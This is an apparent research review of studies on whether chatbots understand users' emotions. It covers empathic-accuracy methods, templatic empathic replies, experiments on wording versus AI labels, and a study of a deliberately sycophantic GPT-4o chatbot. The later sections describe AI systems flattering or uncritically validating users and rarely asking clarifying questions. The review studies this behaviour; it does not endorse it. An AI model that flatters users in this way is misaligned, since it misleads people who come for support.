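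Longer conversations also give users a chance to notice when they have been misread. One user typed "simple steps to adopt", and the chatbot answered about adopting a child. The user had meant adopting a kind but firm style of leadership, and complained that the chatbot should have asked. The misreading did lower the rating in this case, because the reply was specific enough for the user to see the mistake. If the chatbot had said only that big changes take courage, the user might still have felt understood.

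### Scoring accuracy between people

Researchers began studying how accurately people read one another long before chatbots could converse well. The psychologist William Ickes, who called this ability *empathic accuracy*, developed the best-known method for measuring it. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer et al., 2024) describes how the method works.

1. Researchers film someone, called the target, in a conversation or answering questions.
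2. The target watches the film, which stops at certain points, and writes down what they were thinking and feeling at each one.
3. Another person, the perceiver, watches the film with the same stops and guesses what the target was thinking and feeling. The perceiver may be a stranger or may have taken part in the conversation.
4. Independent coders compare each guess with the target's own account and score the match on a scale of three or four points.

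Suppose the cleaner wrote at one stop, "I was thinking about him coming home drunk." The guess "she's angry with her manager" would get the lowest score, "she's dreading something about the evenings" might get a middle score, and "she's afraid of being at home with him" would get the highest. The target's account is the standard because nobody else has access to her thoughts.

A simpler method uses a dial instead of words. In *Age Differences in Women's Empathic Accuracy Within Long-Term Marriages* (2024), Brown, Wells and colleagues filmed 154 married couples discussing a disagreement for 15 minutes. Each spouse then watched the film twice, rating their own feelings once and their partner's once by turning a dial between "very negative" and "very positive". Researchers using this method compute accuracy as either the correlation between the two sets of ratings or the difference between them,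 which can give different results. If a wife rates her own feelings 2, 3 and 5 at three moments and her husband guesses 5, 6 and 8, the correlation is perfect, although he has missed how unhappy she was.

Hodges and colleagues know of one study that used both Ickes's method and the dial, and scores on the two were uncorrelated. Knowing whether someone feels bad is apparently a different skill from knowing what they feel bad about. They also report that, in several studies, accuracy on Ickes's method depended more on what targets said than on their expressions or gestures. This is mildly encouraging for systems that receive only text.

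There is surprisingly little evidence that people feel more understood by those who read them more accurately, partly because studies that use Ickes's method have seldom asked targets how well the perceiver understood them. Research on couples has mostly compared accuracy with relationship satisfaction. *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication* cites meta-analytic results showing a "weak but robust" link between the two. It reports only that the association between actual accuracy and feeling understood varies from study to study.

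Studies differ on whether accurately understanding a partner goes with a better relationship. In *Understanding the Links Between Perceiving Gratitude and Romantic Relationship Satisfaction*, people were more satisfied when their partner accurately judged how grateful they were. In couples where one partner has chronic pain, some studies have linked empathic responses to better relationships, but *Empathy and validation in chronic pain couples*, a systematic review, also describes a study that found no significant association for accuracy about pain. According to *Love Lost in Translation*, partners become less close when one of them correctly reads a thought that threatens the relationship, such as attraction to somebody else. A weak average link between accuracy and relationship quality could therefore hide strong positive and negative effects that partly cancel out.

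Hodges and colleagues suggest that the link is also weak because misreadings often go unnoticed. A speaker cannot tell that a listener has misunderstood unless the listener says what they think is going on or acts on it. Chatbots could do better than people here, because a specific paraphrase shows the user how the chatbot has interpreted them.

### PAIR

A study from October 2026 comes closer than any of these studies to measuring both perceived understanding and accuracy in conversations with a machine. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, built an agent that estimates how a user feels, talks with them about it, and estimates how they feel afterwards. Nineteen American adults aged 18 to 33, none of them in psychological or psychiatric treatment, used it for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions. Half the sessions lasted less than three minutes.

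In each session, the user typed or spoke an account of something that had happened. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, analyzed the event using a prompt based on *appraisal theory*, which explains emotions by how people evaluate what happens to them. The model also had an interview with the user from the first day, one earlier event with the user's ratings of it, and a short memory of past sessions. From all this it estimated, on scales from 1 to 9, how pleasant the user's feeling was, how agitated or calm they were, and how much in control they felt. Users rated themselves on the same three scales.

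The estimates then helped the agent choose how to help, such as by getting the user to change the situation or see it differently. In the conversation that followed, the agent was meant to ask for context, acknowledge the emotion and only then suggest something to do. Afterwards, users rated their feelings again and scored how well the agent had understood them from 1 to 7.

The agent estimated fairly well how pleasant or unpleasant people felt. Its estimates were off by 1.2 points on average and correlated with users' ratings at 0.68. They were nearly as close for feelings of control (1.3 points, 0.54) but poor for agitation (1.7 points, 0.24). The agent worked only from text, even when users spoke, so it couldn't use their tone of voice. Eight users described cases in which it misjudged how strongly they felt.

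Ratings for understanding averaged 5.45 out of 7 and had little to do with these errors. A negative correlation between the two would mean that users felt better understood when the estimates were closer. The correlation's 95% intervals were −0.17 to 0.15 for pleasantness, −0.08 to 0.13 for agitation and −0.05 to 0.26 for control, so a slight link is possible but a strong one is very unlikely.

The study doesn't show that users' sense of being understood was an illusion. Users were judging the conversation, not the estimates, which Quan and colleagues withheld to avoid influencing their ratings. The three estimates also leave out most of what people mean by understanding. An agent could have correctly rated the cleaner at 2 out of 9 for pleasantness while mistaking her fear for hurt. It could also have misjudged her agitation by three points but understood that she was afraid to be at home.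 One user valued the agent for identifying "what was responsible" for an emotion she couldn't name, which an estimate of pleasantness doesn't measure.

Users' corrections of the agent might be a better sign of misunderstanding. These corrections concerned the context, the agent's memory and the kind of support users wanted, as well as the emotion. On average, users' ratings of how pleasant they felt fell by 0.27 points over sessions with corrections and rose by 0.56 points over the others. The difference was statistically significant among the 12 users who had both kinds of session.

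The system asked for a correction only when a user had rated its understanding at 4 or below, so the corrected sessions are the ones in which people felt misunderstood, and misreadings they didn't notice count as successes. Being misunderstood may have made people feel worse, but people who already felt worse may also have rated the agent more harshly. If the two averages are taken over sessions, only about 45 of the 1,093 were corrected. The study had no control group, so it can't show how people would have felt after just writing about their day.

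Fourteen of the 19 users said they valued the agent's clarifying and follow-up questions, and one felt it had a good grasp after "going back and forth three, four times". This fits the earlier argument that questions can make feeling understood a better guide to accuracy. But nine users said their corrections did not last, or that they eventually stopped making them. If users make fewer corrections over time, it could be because the system has become more accurate or because they have given up.

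### Measuring both in the same conversation

A study could adapt Ickes's method to chatbots quite easily. Before the conversation, each user would write a private note about what had happened, what they felt and what they needed. Afterward, they would rate how well the chatbot had understood them, before seeing any assessment of its accuracy. Coders who didn't know these ratings would then compare the note with the interpretation implied by the chatbot's replies. The cleaner's note would probably have mentioned her partner, and the coders would have marked the reply about not being consulted as a misreading, whatever she thought of it.

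The coders should work from the replies rather than a separate summary, because a model may summarize well when asked and still reply as if it had missed the point. They should also compare each conversation with a note by another user who had a similar problem. If "she feels hurt and ignored" fits the other user's note nearly as well as her own, the match is weak evidence that the chatbot understood her in particular.

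The result would be measured values for the two figures invented for the example. Estimating how often misread users feel understood, to within ten percentage points, takes up to about 100 conversations in which the chatbot misreads the user. If it misreads the user in 40% of conversations, that means about 250 conversations in total, and more if the same people take part repeatedly. Suh and colleagues collected almost three times as many.

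In a private note, people leave out what they are ashamed of and what they haven't realised. To judge danger, researchers would also need a clinician's assessment. They could also show users the coders' comparison at the end and ask them to rate the chatbot's understanding again. If the misread users lowered their ratings sharply, their first ratings would have depended on not knowing about the mistake. If they didn't, they were probably rating something other than accuracy, such as warmth or the relief of having told somebody.

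## What the replies contain: analyses of the text

Researchers can label what each part of a chatbot's reply does without asking users anything. The labels show how often chatbots restate, affirm and ask questions, and therefore how often a user gets a chance to correct a misunderstanding. They don't show whether the chatbot understood the user correctly.

### Ten tactics

In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues divided written empathy into ten "tactics". They drafted the list from research on empathy and social support, then revised it while coding real replies. Letters mark the seven tactics that appear in the template described below.

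| Tactic | Letter | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | The writer's own reaction, such as "I'm so sorry" |
| Paraphrasing | P | Restating or interpreting the person's situation or feelings |
| Validation | V | Affirming or normalising feelings, such as "that makes sense" |
| Empowerment | E | Praising the person's strength, worth or ability |
| Reappraisal | R | Offering another way to see the situation |
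| Advice | A | Suggesting something the person could do |
| Information | I | Giving facts, explanations or resources |
| Self-disclosure | | Describing the writer's own experience |
| Assistance | | Offering to help personally |
| Questioning | | Asking about the person's feelings or situation |

Paraphrasing and validation are slightly broader categories than mirroring and emotional validation. "You must be terrified" counts as a paraphrase even if the person never mentioned fear, and "that's hard" counts as validation.

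The first of the two studies used 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family, work, travel and mental health. Twenty-seven people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies, with instructions to write as a close friend would. Three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) replied to every post, with instructions to act as a peer supporter and write 100 to 150 words. Three raters labelled a shared sample of 100 replies phrase by phrase and agreed fairly well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect). One of them then labelled the rest.

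In the larger second study, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 wrote 2,962 replies to 1,000 new posts. The human replies were the top-voted Reddit comments of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the replies.

Between 95% and 100% of each model's replies contained a paraphrase, and between 89% and 96% contained validation. Questions were rare. In the first study, they appeared in 5.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 10.9% of Llama's and 0.9% of Qwen's.

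The psychology graduates' replies also contained paraphrasing in 91% of cases. The graduates used about as many different tactics per reply as the models did, but their replies differed more from one another. The Reddit commenters paraphrased and validated less, and 68% of their comments included a personal story, while none of the models' replies in the first study did.

The validation rates from the second study are less reliable than those from the first. When Gueorguieva and colleagues tested Claude on the hand-coded replies, its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed and mistaken labels, was 0.74 for paraphrasing but only 0.59 for validation. Those scores depend on marking the right words, though, and misjudging where a phrase begins matters little when determining whether a reply validates at all. The hand-coded rates were also 90% or more.

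### The template

If each reply becomes a string of letters, its order becomes visible too. Gueorguieva and colleagues searched the first study's strings for patterns that fitted many replies and covered much of each one. The shortest they report, Pattern 1, is

X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+

In this notation, square brackets mean any of the letters inside, a plus sign means one or more of them in a row, and a question mark makes an item optional. A matching reply may open with an emotional expression. It then has a run of paraphrasing, validation or both, possibly another emotional expression or some empowerment, and then a run of advice, information, paraphrasing or any mix of these. The match must start at the beginning of the reply but can stop before the end.

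Here is an invented reply to the hospital cleaner, coded by the same rules:

| Words | Letter | Part of Pattern 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry." | X | X? |
| "They took you off nights without asking you," | P | [PV]+ |
| "and it makes complete sense that" | V | [PV]+ |
| "you can't stop crying." | P | [PV]+ |
| "You will get through this." | E | [XE]? |
| "You could ask your manager for a meeting." | A | [AIP]+ |
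| "Many hospitals have a procedure for disputing rota changes." | I | [AIP]+ |
| "You deserve to be heard." | E | (not covered) |

The string for the cleaner's reply is XPVPEAIE, and Pattern 1 covers its first seven letters. Four longer patterns extend Pattern 1 with alternating runs of [VXER]+ and [AIP]+, and the shortest of them would cover all eight letters.

The table gives the share of replies that fit. The last column also counts replies that a shorter pattern covers from start to finish.

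| Writers | Pattern 1 | Longest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | |
| Psychology graduates | 61.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| *Second study (held out)* | | |
| Reddit commenters | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3 | 61.9% | 59.9% |

The researchers had fitted the patterns to the first study, so the second is the fairer test. The models' replies still matched the patterns far more often than people's did. When the longest pattern matched a model's reply, it covered 81% to 91% of the reply on average.

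Pattern 1 is easier to match than it looks. An opening such as "It's understandable that you're overwhelmed" (VP) satisfies it without any advice, because P belongs to both required runs. The longest pattern is better evidence of a formula, but it is also loose. It allows seven of the ten tactics in runs of any length and mainly excludes self-disclosure, offers of help and questions. A comment that begins "I went through this last year" fails to match at the first letter, so the commenters' habit of telling their own stories probably explains a good part of their low score.

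### Replies that don't ask

The invented reply to the cleaner is based entirely on the assumption that her trouble is with her manager, and it gives her no opening to correct this. The advice doesn't reveal the misreading either, because meeting with the manager is a reasonable suggestion whether she is hurt or frightened.

The reply that Gueorguieva and colleagues use to illustrate their coding shows the same gap in a more serious case. Someone had written about rages over a video game that led to self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo said it was sorry, restated the rage and the self-harm, called the passion for the game understandable, and listed six strategies, beginning with time limits and ending with professional help. But it didn't ask what the person had done to themselves or whether they were safe. This is only one reply, from a model released in 2023, and the longest pattern covers 81% of it.

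The single-reply format may account for some of the missing questions, because a question has little use when no answer will follow. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) instead used scripts with several client messages. Seventeen licensed therapists and seven chatbots (May 2024 versions) responded to the same two fictional clients. The therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times on average, or roughly once per 60 words, and the chatbots 3.4 times, or roughly once per 400 words. The chatbots made 7.4 suggestions on average, compared with the therapists' 3.0. The therapists asked more often even though the client's next message was fixed in advance and didn't depend on what either group had asked.

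A chatbot gave advice to a man whose family disapproved of his girlfriend. One therapist who read the advice objected that nobody knew whether he had met her "last week or last night" or three years ago.

In everyday use, correcting mistakes falls largely on users. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of general conversations with OpenAI's models and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of theirs. People playing the assistant in another dataset clarified just as rarely, so the 2% alone doesn't show a fault in the chatbots. The users they helped made corrections in only 3% of turns, though the tasks differed and the comparison is rough. The corrections also cover only the mistakes that users noticed, such as getting Python when they wanted JavaScript.

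### Whether a formula is a fault

A reply that follows a template can still suit the person who receives it. Someone who has just described a bad week may want sympathy first and suggestions afterwards, and a reply can follow that order while responding closely to what they wrote. Gueorguieva and colleagues call their findings "descriptive, rather than prescriptive" and note that the models' replies refer back to each post. They suggest that the template may be why readers rate such replies as highly empathic. Experiments comparing AI and human replies examine these ratings directly.

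Human professionals also use formulas. When ChatGPT told one of Scholich and colleagues' fictional clients that it was understandable to feel disheartened and confused, a therapist called this "very similar to what I think therapists would say". Another approved of a restatement by Replika because their own training had taught them to do the same. The psychology graduates' replies matched Pattern 1 five times as often as the Reddit commenters' did. Training could explain this too, although Gueorguieva and colleagues can't rule out that a few of the graduates used AI.

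Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that responding the same way across situations implies, almost by definition, some insensitivity to context, but this doesn't seem to follow. A doctor who opens every consultation with "What's brought you in today?" is following a formula, and it is a good one because each patient answers differently. The therapists' routine in Scholich and colleagues' study also included a step that brought in new information. The worrying thing about the models' template is that it lacks this step, which a chatbot could add while staying just as formulaic.

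Replies also appear to vary with the situation. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had a much newer model, GPT-5.6, answer 2,991 Reddit posts, some venting and some asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models labelled nine behaviours in the replies, and their labels agreed substantially with those of clinically trained raters. Replies to venting posts contained more soothing than replies to posts asking for advice, by 0.58 standard deviations.

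Newer models still often validate users' feelings. Chi and colleagues found that three soothing behaviours, including validation, each appeared in 80% to 93% of GPT-5.6's replies. Three endorsing behaviours, which include agreeing with the user about what caused a problem or who was in the wrong, each appeared in only 19% to 40%, so the model often validated feelings without taking the user's side. Playing a friend made it endorse more and offer fewer new perspectives, while playing a therapist had the opposite effect. Both roles increased soothing. Asking questions was not among the nine behaviours studied, so the study does not show whether newer models ask more than the older ones did.

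Untrained readers often missed the difference between validating and endorsing. By majority vote, they identified only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had found, and they considered the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful.

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark led by the company Hippocratic AI, also found less variety in models' replies than in people's, in this case in longer exchanges. People and models each wrote the next message in 300 unfinished support conversations. The gap between the most and least used of 15 support strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 for the various model families, which relied on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. This was partly because the models were instructed to acknowledge feelings. In an exploratory set of 20 conversations where the person seeking help was angry or resistant,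 people more often named the tension, while the models tended to keep reassuring.

### Acknowledging and restating

Some signals of attention fail to convince people that they are being listened to. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice system built on a version of GPT-4o interview 15 university students about their use of AI. Two researchers coded all 428 of its turns. In 27.1% of them, the bot did nothing but acknowledge the answer, with remarks such as "wow, that's interesting", and in only 7.0% did it restate what the student had said.

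In interviews afterwards with a human researcher, students described the bot's acknowledgements as hollow. One complained that it kept "commonly repeating, wow, you really seem to understand". Students who praised its listening pointed to the restatements, and one liked how it would "repeat it in different ways" so that it seemed to be listening. Restatements change with every answer, so they don't become noticeable through repetition as a stock phrase does. If the same holds for emotional conversations, the models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' studies used the more convincing signal, restatement, in nearly every reply, whether or not they had understood the post.

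This finding is only suggestive because it comes from fifteen sessions. The researchers settled their coding disagreements by discussion and didn't calculate a measure of reliability. They also didn't test whether students who heard more restatements felt better listened to. They gave each turn only one code, so a restatement followed by a question may have been coded as a question.

The bot was instructed to ask questions and did so in 230 of the 428 turns. Zhang and colleagues coded only 21 turns as probes, which asked for detail or an example about something the student had just said. The other turns with questions mostly moved on through the outline or asked several questions at once. The students did not always volunteer more. One "didn't feel the need to delve deeper" when answering a machine.

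## Experiments comparing AI and human replies

Coding the text of replies can't show whether readers feel better understood by a chatbot than by a person. The simplest experiment would give some people a chatbot's reply and others a person's, then compare their ratings. But equal ratings could mean either that the replies were equally well written, or that the chatbot's were better but people rated them lower than they otherwise would have because they dislike hearing from a machine.

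Researchers can separate the effect of a reply's words from the effect of its label by randomly varying both who writes the reply, an AI or a person, and whom they name as its writer. This produces four groups of readers. The effect of the words is the difference in how understood readers feel after AI-written and human-written replies, averaged over both labels. The effect of the label is the difference between replies labeled as AI and replies labeled as human, averaged over both kinds of writer. The design also shows whether an AI label reduces feeling understood more for AI-written replies than for human-written ones. Its drawback is that researchers have to deceive half of the participants.

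### Feeling heard by Bing Chat

Yin, Jia and Wakslak used this design in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), and several later experiments build on theirs. Participants recorded an account of a complex situation they were dealing with and rated how strongly they felt six emotions. Either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat then read a transcript and wrote a reply meant to make the speaker feel understood. The researchers kept the AI's replies to about the median length of the human ones, so length can't explain the results. Finally, 456 people read the reply to their own story, which was labeled as written by either another person or Bing Chat.

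The score for feeling heard was the average of six ratings (understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for). Participants also rated how accurately the reply captured what they had said, whether the responder had understood them, and how connected they felt to the responder. A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("Experiments and statistical analysis practice"), re-ran the analysis on the published data, with these results:

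| Rating (maximum 7) | Effect of AI wording | Effect of AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 |
| Responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 |
| Connection to responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

Bing Chat's wording made people feel more heard, but being told that a reply came from Bing Chat made them feel less heard by about the same amount. Wakslak says in a USC news release (2024) that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out". People who knew they were reading Bing Chat felt as well understood as people who knew they were reading another participant (*d* = 0.01). The AI label made people feel less heard by the same amount when a person had written the reply.

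The penalty was much smaller among people who liked Bing Chat. The AI label lowered feeling heard by about 0.9 points for someone with a neutral attitude, but by less than 0.1 for someone two points above neutral. This may mean the penalty will shrink as people come to like chatbots. But if participants stated their attitude after reading the reply, a good reply labeled as Bing Chat's could have improved their opinion of it, which would produce the same pattern.

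In a follow-up, outside raters found more emotional support in the AI's replies than in the human ones (5.8 against 4.6 out of 7) and less practical support (3.3 against 4.3). Yin and colleagues suggest that practical suggestions may be less effective at making people feel heard. However, the amount of practical support in a reply was almost uncorrelated with how heard its recipient felt (−0.02), so there is little evidence that the suggestions did any harm. The human replies more likely made people feel less heard because they offered less emotional support.

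### Who read the emotions better

Bing Chat and the human writers also guessed how strongly each person had felt the six emotions. The data contain both sets of guesses for 221 people. Bing Chat was closer on sadness (off by 1.25 points on average, versus 1.58 for the human writers), fear (1.58 versus 1.85), disgust and happiness. The two did equally well on anger, and the difference for surprise wasn't statistically significant. Averaged over all six emotions, Bing Chat was off by 1.29 points and the human writers by 1.49.

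The AI was slightly better at naming emotions than untrained people who were trying to understand. The lead is small, but it counts against the blanket claim that a chatbot's reply has no understanding behind it.

The result doesn't show that Bing Chat understood anyone's particular situation. Somebody who has lost a job is likely to be worried and unlikely to be happy, so a reader can guess well from what people usually feel. The hospital cleaner's message would probably have misled both Bing Chat and a human writer.

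In one published exchange, a person couldn't decide whether to repair a truck or buy another. Bing Chat replied that this sounded "very stressful" and that both options had pros and cons. It guessed that the person's fear and anger were each 3 out of 7, but the person had rated both at 1. The person's score for feeling heard was 3.8, well below the average. This is only one case, but the data include the guesses and ratings for everyone who received an AI reply, so researchers could check whether people generally felt more heard when the guesses were closer.

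### Physicians and crisis volunteers

Untrained strangers are an easy comparison. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, compared ChatGPT with physicians who had answered medical questions on a Reddit forum. The 1,454 participants each read one of 65 questions with one answer, imagined that they were the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. The averages were:

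| | Labelled as a physician's | Labelled as a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's wording raised the rating by 1.07 points under the physician label and 0.97 under the chatbot label, or 1.02 on average. The chatbot label lowered the rating by 0.30 on average. When correctly labeled, ChatGPT's replies therefore scored well above physicians' replies, whereas Bing Chat's had only matched those of other participants. Ratings of quality and trust followed the same pattern.

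The physicians' manner probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Coders who didn't know who wrote each answer rated how hurried it seemed on a three-point scale, and the physicians averaged 2.42 against ChatGPT's 1.11. ChatGPT's answers also contained more validation and more signs of active listening. But the physicians were anonymous volunteers answering strangers on a forum, and Ruben and colleagues warn that they may write quite differently to their own patients. The study also didn't check whether the answers were medically correct.

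*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 outside raters compared AI and human replies to short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences. In the third experiment, volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies and a version of GPT-4 wrote the others. Raters who didn't know the source scored GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher for compassion, on a scale from 1 to 5, and preferred them 74% of the time. When other raters saw accurate labels, the gap shrank to 0.38 points and they preferred GPT-4's replies 62% of the time.

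In a fourth experiment, with labels, GPT-4 led by 0.24 points on understanding, 0.30 on validation and 0.55 on caring. Its lead was largest on caring, the quality it is least likely to have. The understanding score partly measured mirroring, because it covered whether the reply paraphrased the experience, asked more about it and expressed understanding.

The comparison with "experts" is also weak because only five crisis volunteers wrote replies, and they had trained to help callers by telephone. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that raters judged the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than those of ordinary online participants picked for writing well. Crisis training apparently doesn't make people better at writing consoling replies. It may make them better at finding out whether a caller is in danger, but the experiment didn't test this, since nobody was in danger and the writers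 couldn't ask questions.

The studies agree well on the direction of the wording and label effects, which Ong and colleagues' review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, calls "dueling effects." The sizes of these effects vary with the human writers and with what the raters are asked to judge, so it makes little sense to quote a single figure for how much more empathic AI is than people.

### Which ratings the label lowers

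*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,282 participants. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. These participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive than other participants did, and felt better after reading them. This held for short and long replies, different delays and several language models.

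In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated one of the experiments with 272 participants and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds while a person or an AI was supposedly writing, and then read an AI's reply. The label effect was *d* = 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original. The two figures are too close to show that the effect has grown, but they give no sign that better models have removed it.

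In one set of experiments, Rubin and colleagues had the AI emphasise either understanding the person, sharing their feelings or caring about them. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, labelling a reply as AI or human made almost no difference to ratings of replies that emphasised understanding, but a clear difference to ratings of the others. Zhao found something similar when participants rated these aspects of a reply separately. The AI label lowered ratings of understanding less than the other ratings, and the drop was not statistically significant, although the study was too small to rule one out.

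Yin and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. Labeling a reply as Bing Chat's lowered ratings of connection by 0.93 points and of "responder understood me" by 0.70, but ratings of accuracy by only 0.32. People therefore seem readier to accept that a chatbot's reply is accurate than that the chatbot has understood them.

The AI label mostly reduces people's sense that somebody cares, and has less effect on their confidence that the reply is right about them. This counts against the idea that the label effect is a sensible correction for chatbots' fluency, since such a correction should mostly reduce that confidence. The cleaner, for example, might well decide that a chatbot can't care about her and still accept its explanation of why she was crying.

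In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, however, people rated medical advice as less reliable when the label named an AI as its author (*d* = 0.28), and as less empathic by about the same amount. They found it just as easy to understand. So people do sometimes doubt the content, at least when the subject is their health. But in both experiments that varied the label and the actual author independently, an AI label lowered the ratings of human and AI wording about equally. No experiment here tested whether it also lowers the ratings of correct and mistaken readings equally. If it does, it makes people more cautious without helping them tell which replies to doubt.

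The same study of medical advice found that advice labeled "human + AI" scored no better for empathy or reliability than advice labeled "AI". In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, people who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated it as less empathic. Zhao found a weak tendency in the same direction that wasn't statistically significant. This could be a problem for tools that help people write supportive messages. APS describes a study in which peer supporters on a mental health platform received suggestions from an AI, and raters often found the joint messages more empathic than those people wrote alone. The recipients might have felt differently if they had suspected that AI had helped.

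### Choosing a human anyway

Outside the laboratory, people usually know whether they are writing to a chatbot and can choose not to. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, therefore let participants choose who or what would reply to them, and truthfully identified the source. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each one, they chose a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI" and read a reply from that source.

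In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives for which they wanted empathy, and chose either a human or GPT-4o as the source for each. Participants who had used both sources later received replies to two of these situations, one they had assigned to a human and one they had assigned to GPT-4o.

| Study | Situations | Human writers | Chose the human | AI's lead on feeling heard (7-point scale) |
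|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imagined | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (overall quality) |
| 2 | Imagined | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | Imagined | Crisis responders and selected online participants | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | Their own | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The preference for humans was consistent but mild, and between 11% and 26% of participants chose the AI most of the time. The AI's lead was much smaller in the third study, which used the better human replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected. Those replies were to different situations, half of which were happy, so the quality of the writing may not be the only reason for the smaller lead.

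Wenger and colleagues call this pattern the "AI empathy choice paradox". The ratings call for some caution because participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen for each situation. They may have sent the AI the problems they expected it to handle well and saved the harder ones for a person. Random assignment would have prevented this, but it would also have removed the choice the study was about. Yin and colleagues did assign replies at random and also found that people preferred the AI's words, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the AI's higher ratings.

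Someone may prefer a human reply, even if a machine would write a better one, because they want a person to know what happened to them. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that participants in Rubin and colleagues' studies were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when a chatbot's was available immediately. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, some chose to wait just for a human to read their story, without getting a reply. Many also expected a human to understand them better, though they might be disappointed if the human is a stranger replying in writing.

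Wenger and colleagues also tested part of Perry's argument that people value empathy because it takes effort. Participants felt more heard when they thought a reply had taken more effort. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.09 more points of feeling heard for human replies and 0.72 more for AI replies. But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans.

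This result is strange, since the participants knew which replies came from a machine that can produce a paragraph in seconds. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as if the AI were human, or may have seen effort in a careful reply without thinking about how it was made. The first explanation seems more likely, because a question about effort makes little sense when applied to a machine. People may also have given high effort ratings to any reply they liked, in which case the correlation is weak evidence that effort makes people feel heard. In any of these cases, a reply can look effortful when it took no effort to write, so apparent effort is poor evidence of care.

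### Strangers and single replies

Almost all the human writers in these experiments were strangers to the people they comforted. A friend of the cleaner might write a clumsier message than GPT-4o but know what her partner is like. The experiments don't test how much this knowledge improves accuracy, or whether a chatbot that remembers months of conversation might have some of the same advantage.

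Readers also judged a single reply and couldn't respond to it. These limits matter because feeling heard doesn't reliably lead to better decisions or lasting relief. The USC release says AI-written replies left people with more hope and less distress, a real benefit even if it was brief. It doesn't show what they did about the situation they had described, or how they felt a week later.

Some procedures also removed the cases most useful for judging accuracy. Ruben and colleagues left out answers that asked the patient for more information (12 of the 195 in the original collection), because a question implies that the conversation will continue. Zhao excluded eight participants who received replies from the model that were irrelevant to their experience. One had entered "Asking about natal charts" as an emotional experience, and the model explained what natal charts are. Both exclusions make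 sense in experiments about wording and labels.

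## Experiments that vary how much the system validates

AI and human replies differ in advice, polish and much else, so comparing them can't show how much of the feeling of being understood comes from validation. A more direct test keeps the language model the same and changes how much it affirms the user. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies based on this idea, with 3,075 American adults.

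### Three versions of one chatbot

The chatbots all ran on the same version of GPT-4o, with identical instructions about tone and format. The *sycophantic* one had instructions to agree with users' views and support them. The *neutral* one presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Because language models tend to affirm people unprompted, a second pass removed any validating or affirming language from its replies. The *challenging* one questioned users' views and offered counterarguments. It had the neutral instructions plus a hidden exchange at the start, in which a user asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning.

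The second pass would presumably remove both "that sounds exhausting" and "you were right to walk out". The sycophantic and neutral systems therefore differ in both emotional validation and agreement with the user, and the experiments can't show which of the two produced a given effect.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on and rated how important four kinds of support would be, some for support from a person close to them and others for support from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed such a situation with the sycophantic or the neutral system, then rated the support it gave. The table shows both sets of differences as *d*.

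| Kind of support | Wanted more from people than from AI | Sycophantic system rated above neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (clarity about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
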